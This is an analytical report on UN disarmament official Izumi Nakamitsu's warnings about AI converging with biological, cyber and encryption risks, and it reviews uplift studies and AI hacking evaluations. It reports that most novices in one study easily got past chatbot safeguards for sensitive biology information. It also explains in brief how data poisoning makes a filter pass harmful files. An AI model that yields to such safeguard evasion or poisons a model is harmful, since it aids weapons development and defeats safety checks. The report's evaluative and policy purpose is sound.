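# Izumi Nakamitsu on AI combined with biological, cyber, nuclear and space threats

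## Nakamitsu's office and what she means by convergence

Izumi Nakamitsu is the United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. She heads the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which is part of the UN Secretariat and deals with nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons and, increasingly, with military uses of new technologies. In speeches to UN bodies and conferences, she has argued that artificial intelligence makes other dangers worse by combining with them, and that arms control rules are falling behind because States wrote them for one weapon or one domain at a time. Diplomats call this combination "convergence", but they use the word loosely, and her argument is easier to defend under some meanings than others.

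### Her post and its limits

Secretary-General António Guterres appointed Nakamitsu High Representative in March 2017. She was the first Japanese woman to become an Under-Secretary-General, according to the Government of Japan's *Japan-UN Partnership*. In October 2025 she opened the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, for what she said was the ninth time (*Remarks to the Opening of the 80th Session of the First Committee*, 2025). She was still speaking as High Representative in June 2026, according to UNODA's *High Representative Statements*.

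The post gives her little more than a platform. She can brief and advise, and her office can convene and train. UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2021)* (2021) lists nine briefings she gave the Security Council that year on Syria's chemical weapons alone. In 2026 her office and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran a course for 37 delegates newly arrived in Geneva, as Khotcholava (2026) reported in *UNIDIR and UNODA equip diplomats to navigate a changing disarmament landscape*. In October 2025 she asked governments to weigh any new mandate against the UN's shrinking budget.

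Nakamitsu has no vote and cannot table a draft resolution, so she uses speeches to try to put issues on the agenda of the states that can. According to the United Nations report on the First Committee's 2025 session, states held a general debate over nine meetings, followed by thematic discussions and action on the draft proposals. UNODA had its exchange with the Committee at one meeting, on 21 October, where her deputy represented the office.

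She also speaks for the UN, which has its own positions. Guterres has repeatedly called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, as Megan Roberts of the United Nations Foundation noted in *The UN Security Council Tackles Emerging Technologies*. When Nakamitsu tells States that humans must keep control over the use of force, she is stating UN policy. She may well agree with it, but the speech doesn't show whether she does.

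UNODA files 571 statements from 2018 to 2026 under the title of High Representative, but some of them are by other people. UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2025)* (2025) includes the welcome remarks that Adedeji Ebo, Nakamitsu's deputy, gave at consultations on autonomous weapons in May of that year. Ebo also gave the *Opening Statement to the United Nations Disarmament Commission* (2026) on her behalf in April 2026. His statements are good evidence of the office's position but weaker evidence of her own emphasis or choice of words.

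Reports of the Secretary-General are a less direct source for Nakamitsu's own views. The General Assembly requests them by resolution, and they are issued in Guterres's name. The 2025 United Nations report on science and technology, for example, responds to a request in Assembly resolution 79/23. Her staff may have drafted much of it, but its statements about AI are not hers.

Most of what she says in person concerns a single treaty or domain. Of the ten newest entries on UNODA's list as of 8 December 2025, eight were for meetings with that kind of focus: four on biological weapons, two on landmines, one on nuclear non-proliferation and one on outer space. When she raises AI at such a meeting, her audience has come to discuss a narrower subject.

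### One forum for each domain

Those rooms belong to what diplomats call disarmament regimes. Each regime is a treaty or standing UN process for one kind of weapon or domain, with its own meetings, reporting duties and norms. Under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, a typical regime, member States meet every year, report on their stockpiles and share a norm against the weapon.

Dual-use technology, which serves both peaceful and hostile purposes, fits this arrangement badly. UN peacekeepers, for example, use drones to spot threats early, while armies use them to carry explosives. States cannot ban drones outright without losing the peaceful use, so any rule has to depend on purpose and conduct, which are much harder for outsiders to check than the number of missiles in a silo. In her October 2025 speech, Nakamitsu said that frameworks for dual-use technologies such as AI often fall short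 in managing their spread and misuse.

The division of work looks roughly like this. (ICTs, or information and communications technologies, is the UN's usual term for what others call cyber.)

| Domain | Where States deal with it |
|---|---|
| Biology | Meetings under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) |
| Cyber | The Global Mechanism on ICT security, at work since 2026 |
| Nuclear weapons | Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT); the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material |
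| Outer space | Working groups of the General Assembly; the UN Disarmament Commission |
| Military AI | An expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW); the General Assembly for other military uses |

UNODA's staff divide their own work in a similar way. *The United Nations Disarmament Yearbook* (2022), which UNODA publishes, has one chapter on nuclear weapons and another on biological and chemical weapons, and it covers autonomous weapons under conventional arms. Outer space and information technology share a chapter on emerging issues but have separate entries.

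The processes also run on separate schedules. According to UNODA's *Developments and trends, 2021*, the General Assembly decided in December 2021 to create a working group on responsible behaviour in space. Another working group, on ICTs, held its first substantive session that month. The expert group on autonomous weapons had failed to reach consensus on its chair's draft conclusions. This arrangement did not require any of the three groups to take account of the other two.

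A risk that crosses two domains may have no forum clearly responsible for it. Suppose someone uses an AI system to break into the computers of a high-security laboratory and copies its data on a dangerous virus. Delegates to the cyber process could discuss the break-in, and delegates to the BWC could discuss the virus. But the expert group on autonomous weapons has no reason to look at the AI system that made the break-in possible, which is a commercial product.

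*First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5* (Acheson, 2025) describes First Committee discussions that year ranging from AI to cyberspace to outer space, although the Committee still held a separate thematic debate on outer space. A threat that spans two fields can also become the responsibility of two bodies, which is untidy but not obviously dangerous. The UN therefore has places to discuss combined risks, but no body has the job of writing rules for them. Finding out whether that gap has let any real danger through would require studying specific cases as well as how the UN is organised.

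### Three things that go by one name

Nakamitsu and the diplomats around her call, or imply to be, convergence at least three different things:

1. AI combines with another technology. A program that predicts the shape of proteins goes to work in a laboratory that edits genes, and the laboratory can now design things it could previously only stumble on.
2. AI combines with an existing weapon. An armed drone needs a pilot on a radio link. Add software that picks out the target when an enemy jams the link, and the airframe and the explosive are the same but nobody is steering at the end.
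3. A crisis in one domain spreads to another. Hackers disable a satellite. A nuclear-armed State was relying on that satellite for warning of missile launches, its screens go dark, and its leaders have to guess why.

Other speakers at the UN mostly describe technologies combining with each other. Barbara Woodward, then British ambassador to the UN, told a Security Council meeting on scientific developments that advances in neurotechnology, engineering biology and AI have "a compounding effect" as they intersect (*The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves*). Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, told the Council in October 2024 that quantum computers will one day run AI models that today's most powerful machines cannot (UN Geneva, 2024).

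Drones are stronger evidence because they already exist. Nakamitsu told the First Committee in October 2025 that current wars were speeding the spread of armed drones, with more autonomy and at much lower cost. But the complaint that no forum is responsible is weakest here, because autonomous weapons have had an expert group for years. States have been slow to agree there because they lack the will, not because the issue falls between forums.

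Strictly, convergence means combining two or more technologies, or a new technology with an existing weapon, so that the risk differs from that of each alone. Using the word for a crisis that spreads is a stretch, and "escalation" is the older and better name. The satellite example requires neither such a combination nor AI, because a well-placed missile would blind the same State just as thoroughly. AI can make escalation more likely, for instance by speeding up the hacking or the decision that follows, and the example would then be a case of convergence as well, but anyone making that claim has to show that AI has this effect.

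The distinction matters because these dangers need largely different remedies. If the danger is AI in the gene-editing laboratory, governments need some control over civilian products and the companies that sell them, which arms control has rarely provided. For the drone, they can write a rule about the weapon in an existing forum. For the blinded satellite, the obvious tools are hotlines and promises not to interfere with certain systems, which would help whether or not AI was involved. The use of drones in present wars is therefore not in itself an argument for new controls on biology.

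### From the 2018 agenda to the Security Council

In May 2018, Guterres made new technologies central to UN disarmament policy with an agenda called *Securing Our Common Future*. One part of it, on disarmament for future generations, dealt with emerging means of warfare. Nakamitsu took up the theme the next year in *The Role of Emerging Technologies in Military Conflicts* (Nakamitsu, 2019). It opens with the battlefields of the First World War as an example of weapons developing faster than the rules on their use, then names genome editing, quantum computing and AI together as technologies of great promise. The worry in that opening is about speed, and it applies to each technology even if it never combines with another.

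Security Council members discussed the subject on 17 May 2021 at an Arria-formula meeting organised by China. PassBlue's *China's Agenda for May* (2021) explained that these informal meetings let more UN members take part than formal sessions do. They cannot adopt resolutions. The choice of subject caused surprise, since China usually prefers to keep broad themes such as climate change off the Council's agenda. Roberts read it as an expression of China's view that States should set the rules for new technologies.

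Nakamitsu was one of three briefers. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the others were Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, who was running the office of the UN's technology envoy, and SIPRI's Vincent Boulanin. The organisers' concept note, summarised in Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021), divided the field into AI, digital technology, biotechnology and material technology. It included a question about how the UN system could take "a holistic approach", but the question concerned closing the technology gap between rich and poor countries, not combined weapons risks.

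UNODA lists her address under the title of the meeting. Neither the preview nor Roberts's account of the debate records what she told the Council about technologies acting together, so the meeting dates the subject's arrival there, but her own argument has to be taken from later speeches. UNODA's only other entry for her that day is the opening of a webinar series on norms of behaviour in outer space. Eleven days later she spoke on a report about State conduct in cyberspace. These events dealt with space and cyberspace separately, a division of work she has since criticised.

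States' statements are better documented. Some warned of an arms race fuelled by AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Roberts explained that in such a race armies might field weapons before they understood how those weapons fail, rivals might misjudge the threat, and some might build up other forces in response, "including nuclear weapons". Roberts, an observer, was describing how danger could spread from one domain to another, based on a Council debate in 2021, when AI was still a minor topic for most delegations. Nakamitsu recalled in *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission* (2025) that even in 2023 AI was "still relatively new to many States".

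Not everyone concluded that the UN needed to join up its forums. The Bangladesh Mission to the UN praised the Secretary-General's 2018 agenda for identifying the challenges and asked for progress through "existing platforms", naming the separate groups on cyber security and autonomous weapons. That position is defensible, because those groups had members, mandates and some agreed text, and a new body covering everything would have started without them.

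States also disagreed about who should take part. Belarus wanted governments to have exclusive say over digital policy on their territory, and Russia did not attend. Roberts counted the UN among those who wanted companies, researchers and civil society involved. Nakamitsu took that side in the Council's June 2021 debate on cyberspace, saying that states carry the primary responsibility for security but others have a part in protecting cyberspace, according to Global Issues' *'Remain vigilant' against malicious technologies that could imperil future generations* (2021). This matters for her later argument because private companies build most of the AI in question.

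The June debate was the first formal meeting on cybersecurity held by the Security Council, the one UN body that can bind all States on matters of peace and security. Progress after it was modest. In *Science and Technology at the United Nations Security Council (Part 2)*, Umayam and Niederberger (2024) counted at least eleven Council meetings on cyber and emerging technologies by the middle of 2022, only two of which were formal debates. They found a single formal outcome, a statement on technology in peacekeeping, and no standing agenda item for either subject.

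The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report, *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact*, covers seven fields, from AI and autonomy to materials, and then treats the convergence of technologies as a separate subject. By the spring of 2025, national diplomats were using the term "convergence" without explaining it. Global Issues' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025) quotes Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, as saying that AI should be looked at "in convergence with other technologies and in particular cyber".

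## AI and biological weapons

Nakamitsu's claim about AI is most specific on biology. In November 2025 she told African governments that AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms from designed genetic material, make biological weapons easier to acquire. This is convergence in the first sense, AI combining with another technology. Researchers have now tested part of her claim in a laboratory.

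### A ban without inspectors

The BWC was the first treaty open to all States to ban an entire class of weapons. Zanders (2025) explained in *Marking 50 years of the Biological Weapons Convention* that its members may not develop, produce, otherwise acquire or keep biological and toxin weapons, or use them under any circumstances. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine, though much of its equipment would look the same if it were making a weapon.

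Nobody inspects laboratories for compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). States spent years negotiating a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the text. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls what remains "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". However, in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings for two decades, credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many people had feared.

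Both may be right. Perhaps the ban has held mainly because few governments wanted these weapons. But that would be little reassurance if a new technology let many more people make them.

### Her statements from 2022 to 2025

Her statements go back at least to UNODA's *Izumi Nakamitsu’s video message about the benefits and risks* (2022), released that October, whose title presents scientific advances as both a benefit and a risk to the Convention. At the treaty's review conference the following month, she said that tensions between States had stalled disarmament talks and that norms against other banned weapons were eroding (UN News' *‘Critical opportunity’ to protect against biological warfare, countries hear* (2022)).

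On 26 March 2025, the fiftieth anniversary of the Biological Weapons Convention, Nakamitsu told governments in Geneva that "the instruments of the 20th century" had to be able to meet the challenges of the 21st. She said the use of biological weapons should "not only be unthinkable but also impossible", a phrase UN News used in its headline, *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’*. UNODA's *Commemorating 50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) adds that she called for more diverse voices in biosecurity. Neither account reports that she mentioned AI.

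Eight months later in Nairobi, Nakamitsu (2025) said in *Opening Remarks African Conference on the Biological Weapons Convention* that AI and synthetic biology offer the life sciences "unprecedented opportunities" but also "lower the barriers to the acquisition of biological weapons". Governments that want to keep the world free of such weapons must therefore, she argued, strengthen the norm against them. She added that the national laws that put the Convention into effect "must not be a handbrake on scientific and technological development", because the Convention also protects the peaceful exchange of materials, technology and information.

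She probably included the last step partly because of her audience. Many developing countries suspect that richer ones use biosecurity as a reason to withhold equipment and know-how, and countries have argued about this at BWC meetings for years. She was also encouraging more States to join the Convention. She counted 189 members and eight States that had not joined, five of them African, and congratulated Comoros on joining that February. Kiribati also joined in 2025, bringing the total to 190, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

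Nakamitsu's argument has a gap. Lower barriers matter most for people who could not have made a weapon before, and a norm among governments doesn't bind a terrorist or a lone biologist unless each government turns it into national law and enforces it. She calls for such laws in the same speech, but as part of preparing for disease outbreaks of every kind, and she never says that her argument about AI depends on them.

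Her foreword to UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50 Perspectives from Asia and the Pacific* is more cautious. In it she names AI as one of several fields whose discoveries "create new challenges for biosecurity, safety and verification". On 1 December 2025 she sent a video message to a conference in New Delhi on biosecurity in the global South, according to UNODA's *High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu Delivers a Video Message to the International Conference* (2025). A week later she sent another to the States negotiating in Geneva. In the passages quoted in CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), she blamed the "dual use potential" of new science and called existing measures "under-resourced and ill-equipped".

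That seems to be her latest public statement on the treaty. When the negotiators met again on 7 December 2026, the warning about AI came from Guterres, who said that new tools were making biology's destructive power "more accessible, and faster to unleash" (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*).

### Does AI lower the barriers?

AI's effect on the risk of biological weapons depends partly on the type of AI. Chatbots explain and apply what biologists already know, so they mainly help people who know little biology. Biological design tools propose new molecules or genetic sequences, and until recently only a trained scientist could do much with one. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a June 2025 roundtable in Washington made roughly the same distinction. They said general-purpose models may allow more people to attempt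 something dangerous, while design tools may increase what sophisticated groups can achieve. Nakamitsu's phrase about barriers describes chatbots better than design tools.

On the day Nakamitsu spoke in Nairobi, her own office held a separate online briefing on design tools, listed as UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025).

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether untrained people could make use of chatbots' knowledge. They gave problems from eight test sets, some of which took up to 13 hours, to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants with chatbots were 4.16 times as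 accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four test sets with expert scores for comparison.

The comparison with experts slightly favors the novices, because the experts had no chatbot and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. It is more worrying that the chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them, because users can learn to get better results from them. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive information.

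All of that work took place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory, the largest of its kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading chatbots, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The other half had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

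| Outcome | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, and the one in the second just misses the usual threshold for significance. The chatbot group did have a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single chatbot.

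This is good evidence for the older view that practical skill is the main obstacle. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the judgement and dexterity that people learn by practice and rarely write down. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, writing for Centrum Balticum, argues that this knowledge was important in past weapons programmes and that AI-enabled bioweapons remain a "distant" possibility. In the trial, 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though somebody else had built, equipped and stocked the laboratory for them. An attacker would also have to set up the laboratory, and then turn the product into a weapon.

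But the trial offers limited reassurance, because so few participants finished in either group that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for far higher completion rates, and outside forecasters had expected the chatbots to more than double the rate, from 12% to 27%. The forecasters were wrong about the trial, but its result doesn't settle what better models would do. The same forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

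AI models have also advanced since the trial, which tested chatbots from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as an estimate of the worst case. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reported that AI agents built on chatbots could now operate biological design tools themselves, and that some companies were limiting how quickly the public could get access to them. Such agents make the distinction between chatbots and design tools less clear, because the user no longer needs training to run the design tool, though the user still needs manual skill in the laboratory.

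Nakamitsu's sentence is therefore right about knowledge. For laboratory work, the best experiment shows at most a modest effect, and it used models that are now more than a year old. "May lower some of the barriers" would have been a safer claim in November 2025, and still a reason to act.

### Non-State actors and resolution 1540

UNODA had used almost the same wording a month earlier. Speaking as Nakamitsu's deputy, Ebo (2025) said in *Open Briefing for Member States and International, Regional and Subregional Organizations* that new science could "lower the threshold" for terrorists and other non-State actors seeking weapons of mass destruction. When Nakamitsu gave the equivalent briefing on 9 October 2024, she spoke only of "interconnected threats and risks" and did not mention AI (Nakamitsu (2024), in *Open Briefing for Member States and International, Regional, and Subregional Organizations*).

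Both briefings were about Security Council resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, criminals and other non-State actors. The resolution requires every State, including those that never joined the BWC, to prohibit such actors from acquiring or using these weapons and to control the related materials. It therefore fills a gap in the Nairobi argument, because it obliges governments to act against the people for whom lower barriers would matter most.

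The resolution's weakness is domestic enforcement. Some governments have few laws on dangerous biological materials and few people to apply them, and UNODA can help only when they ask. Ebo reported that the office had helped 23 States with national action plans since 2011, which is slow compared with the pace of AI. The resolution also predates today's chatbots by almost two decades. A State can cite it to require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, one of the defences FAS recommends, but it has no rule about what an AI model may explain.

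### The package in Geneva

As a remedy, Nakamitsu asked African governments to support a package of measures from the BWC's working group. The 2022 review conference created the group to strengthen the treaty in seven areas, from scientific developments to compliance and verification. The group works by consensus, so any member can hold up the result.

The package centers on two new mechanisms. One would help developing countries with peaceful uses of biology, and the other would advise members on science and technology. UNIDIR (2026) described the proposed science mechanism as a body open to all members, together with a small reporting committee. On verification, the December 2025 draft offered only further talks, in which a new working group would develop measures, possibly including legally binding ones.

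None of this would regulate an AI model. Diplomats could learn from the science mechanism what the models can do, which would be useful if the reports came often enough. Some delegations wanted annual reports, and others wanted the five-yearly review conference to consider them. A five-year cycle would be nearly useless for AI. Delegations made progress towards annual reporting in August 2026, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

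Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls the idea of an international agreement on AI and bioweapons "disconnected from reality". This is a serious objection to any proposal for a new AI treaty. Nakamitsu asked for much less, and governments still could not agree to it.

In her December 2025 message, she warned that failure to agree that week would probably delay the measures until 2028 at the earliest. The week ended without a deal. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting of member States, which was supposed to act on the group's report, and the meeting lasted one day instead of three. The group scheduled three more weeks of talks, spread over 2026.

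The first session, in February, brought "modest progress" and a purely procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). Delegations made more progress in August, and by the end of that session they had agreed 93.5% of the text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). However, States can withdraw their agreement to every paragraph if the whole report fails. The remaining text also covered some of the oldest disputes, including export controls.

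Iran and Russia had raised objections in several sessions. The United States also opposed letting non-member donors, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for cooperation. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

The final session opened on 7 December 2026 with five working days to finish. Guterres urged the group to reach consensus that week so that the review conference could take up the report in 2027. The group's chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, had warned in August that even with a deal, some measures could have to wait until the 2032 review conference unless negotiators found a way to put them into effect at once.

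### The American offer of AI verification

On 23 September 2025, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC's ban, with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Russia called the proposal "brilliant", according to the Carnegie Endowment, and NTI also welcomed it.

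AI could usefully search scientific papers, purchasing records and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme, and help States compare the declarations they already make to one another. But software can't determine a government's intentions, a serious limitation because legality under the treaty depends on purpose. Vogel points out that someone could also corrupt the data to produce a false accusation or hide a true one. AI also can't give inspectors a right of entry that governments have refused. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly concludes that AI may improve trust within the treaty but cannot create a verification regime that States have not agreed to.

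The United States has said little about which version it has in mind. At a lunchtime event it held in Geneva on 15 December 2025, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their reporting forms, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, he did not mention verification until his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The American delegation had submitted no working paper to the negotiators that month. When they reconvened in August 2026, the only working paper was from Iran, on attacks against medical and biological facilities. On the first day, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

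## AI, cyber operations and disinformation

Nakamitsu argues that AI makes other dangers worse by combining with them. If she is right, the effect should appear early in hacking, because an AI system that writes working code can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, while making a biological weapon still takes a laboratory and manual skill, even with a chatbot's advice. By 2026 the effect had appeared in hacking. Her claims about encryption and disinformation have less evidence to support them.

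### From the Security Council to Singapore

Nakamitsu briefed the Security Council on 29 June 2021, at its first open debate on cyber security, and did not mention AI. In her text, included in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2021 from the President of the Security Council* (2021), she warned that digital technologies were lowering the barriers to attack for States and everyone else. She also warned that a growing number of incidents, "from disinformation to the disruption of computer networks", was reducing trust between States, and that the difficulty of establishing who was behind an attack could lead to "unintended armed responses and escalation".

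Attribution means establishing who carried out a cyberattack. Hackers hide by routing their traffic through proxy servers, forging addresses and taking over other people's machines, and some plant clues that point to a third country. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains that even when investigators trace an attack to one computer, they may not learn who gave the order. To hold a State responsible, the victim must also show that the State's government controlled, funded, supported or at least knowingly tolerated the hackers.

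Many governments want strong evidence before they publicly accuse another State. That caution makes Nakamitsu's scenario less likely in ordinary times, when doubt usually means that nobody is held responsible for the attack. It would help much less in a crisis, with the power out and troops already on the border.

On 21 October 2025, Nakamitsu spoke at Singapore International Cyber Week, a conference for officials, companies and researchers. AI was now one of her three themes. In *Opening plenary keynote remarks at the Singapore International Cyber Week*, Nakamitsu (2025) said that "the convergence of AI with ICTs" creates new ways to attack and exposes new weaknesses. AI can increase the speed, frequency, scale, sophistication and effect of attacks. It can write malicious code, find vulnerabilities, spread false information and break encryption. She said that AI models can themselves be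 targets and that AI also helps defenders.

Nakamitsu left out attribution, escalation and lower barriers to attack. The omission weakens the speech, because the risk that a hack leads to war is the main reason for a disarmament official to be involved. If AI makes attacks faster and more frequent, a government has less time to find out who is attacking before it must decide what to do. Perhaps she thought an audience of network defenders would care more about the attacks themselves.

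### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered so dangerous that it restricted access. Selected organisations could use it to repair their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Two months later *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, brought together the public evidence. Epoch AI distinguished two skills, both of which an attacker needs. Discovery is finding a weakness in a program, and exploitation is turning a known weakness into a way to crash the program or take control of it.

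Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In one simulated network built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

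It is less clear how much Mythos Preview improved the discovery of vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly run several AI scanners over it before Glasswing began. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

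Nakamitsu was right that AI can find vulnerabilities, and she was probably already right when she spoke in October 2025, because models were good at this before Mythos Preview. Progress since her speech has been quick, and clearer in exploiting vulnerabilities than in finding them. She mentioned exploitation only as "malicious codes". AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

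Simulated networks are a limited guide to real ones. A month after the announcement, many security specialists thought the alarm was overstated (Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026)). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users found people still had to direct the models and check their work. This was somewhat reassuring in May 2026, but the evidence came from a period when Anthropic was still choosing who could use the model.

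Japan's experience later that year is closer to what Nakamitsu had in mind. By late October, more than 100 cyberattacks had hit major sectors there in 2026, and the ruling party wanted an emergency taskforce to strengthen AI defences, according to Martins (2026), in *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan*. The Star's *Japan's cyberattack surge tests its push to strengthen defences* (2026) described the wave as AI-powered, but the number of attacks does not indicate how many would have happened without AI. Paganini (2026), in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, looked at individual cases and concluded that AI helped the hackers work on a larger scale, while old systems and weak security remained key. Of the five things Nakamitsu said AI would increase, scale has good support from these cases and sophistication from the tests. There is weaker evidence that AI makes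 attacks more frequent or more damaging.

### AI models as targets and as defenders

Nakamitsu warns that hackers may attack AI itself by stealing a developer's source code or datasets, or by inserting false or misleading data into a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. For example, if a company trains a filter on files labelled safe or harmful, an attacker who adds enough harmful files labelled safe can cause the filter to let that kind of file through. The company may not notice, because the filter works normally on everything else.

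She gave no examples of either, and she did not mention a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, which a thief would probably want most. Someone who has the weights can run a copy without the company's safeguards. But theft matters less as models that anyone can download improve. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats", which is close to Nakamitsu's wording eight months earlier. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful offensive AI out of the wrong hands.

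Nakamitsu argues that AI can help defenders by blocking phishing and spotting unusual network traffic. Glasswing went further by letting its members fix flaws before anyone exploited them. One member, the security company Palo Alto Networks, said the latest models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Models that are better at writing exploits also help defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms.

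But finding a flaw protects users only after someone repairs it and they install the repair. Epoch AI expects that if such models become widely available, people will have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. A large bank can probably do that, but a small State with few specialists may not be able to, and it could end up less safe even if AI helps defenders on average. The average effect is also hard to estimate, since only one of the tests in Epoch AI's index focused explicitly on defence.

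### Breaking encryption

Nakamitsu's weakest claim in Singapore was that AI can "break existing encryption methods", many of which protect critical infrastructure. She did not say which methods, or how. The clearest public evidence concerns RSA, a widely used method that relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Factoring gets harder as the number of bits in the product increases.

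When Nakamitsu spoke, the public factoring record was 829 bits, set in 2020. In September 2026, people working with AI agents broke it twice in 16 days, first at 862 bits and then at 896 (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Stephen Weis of Anthropic set the second record using Claude and published both primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That works out to about 1,100 processors running at once.

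The recommended minimum today is 2048 bits. *New RSA number factored* gives an 862-bit key a security level of 74 and a 2048-bit key a level of 107. Each level doubles the work, so the larger key would take 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, times the effort to factor. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that monitors the question, estimates that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than an 896-bit key. Both figures are extrapolations, but both put a 2048-bit key out of reach of this approach. The site still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December 2026 and attributed the year's records to faster engineering, not new mathematics.

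Older keys are more vulnerable. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them (Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Operators of power stations and water systems often keep equipment for decades, so some of it may still depend on such keys.

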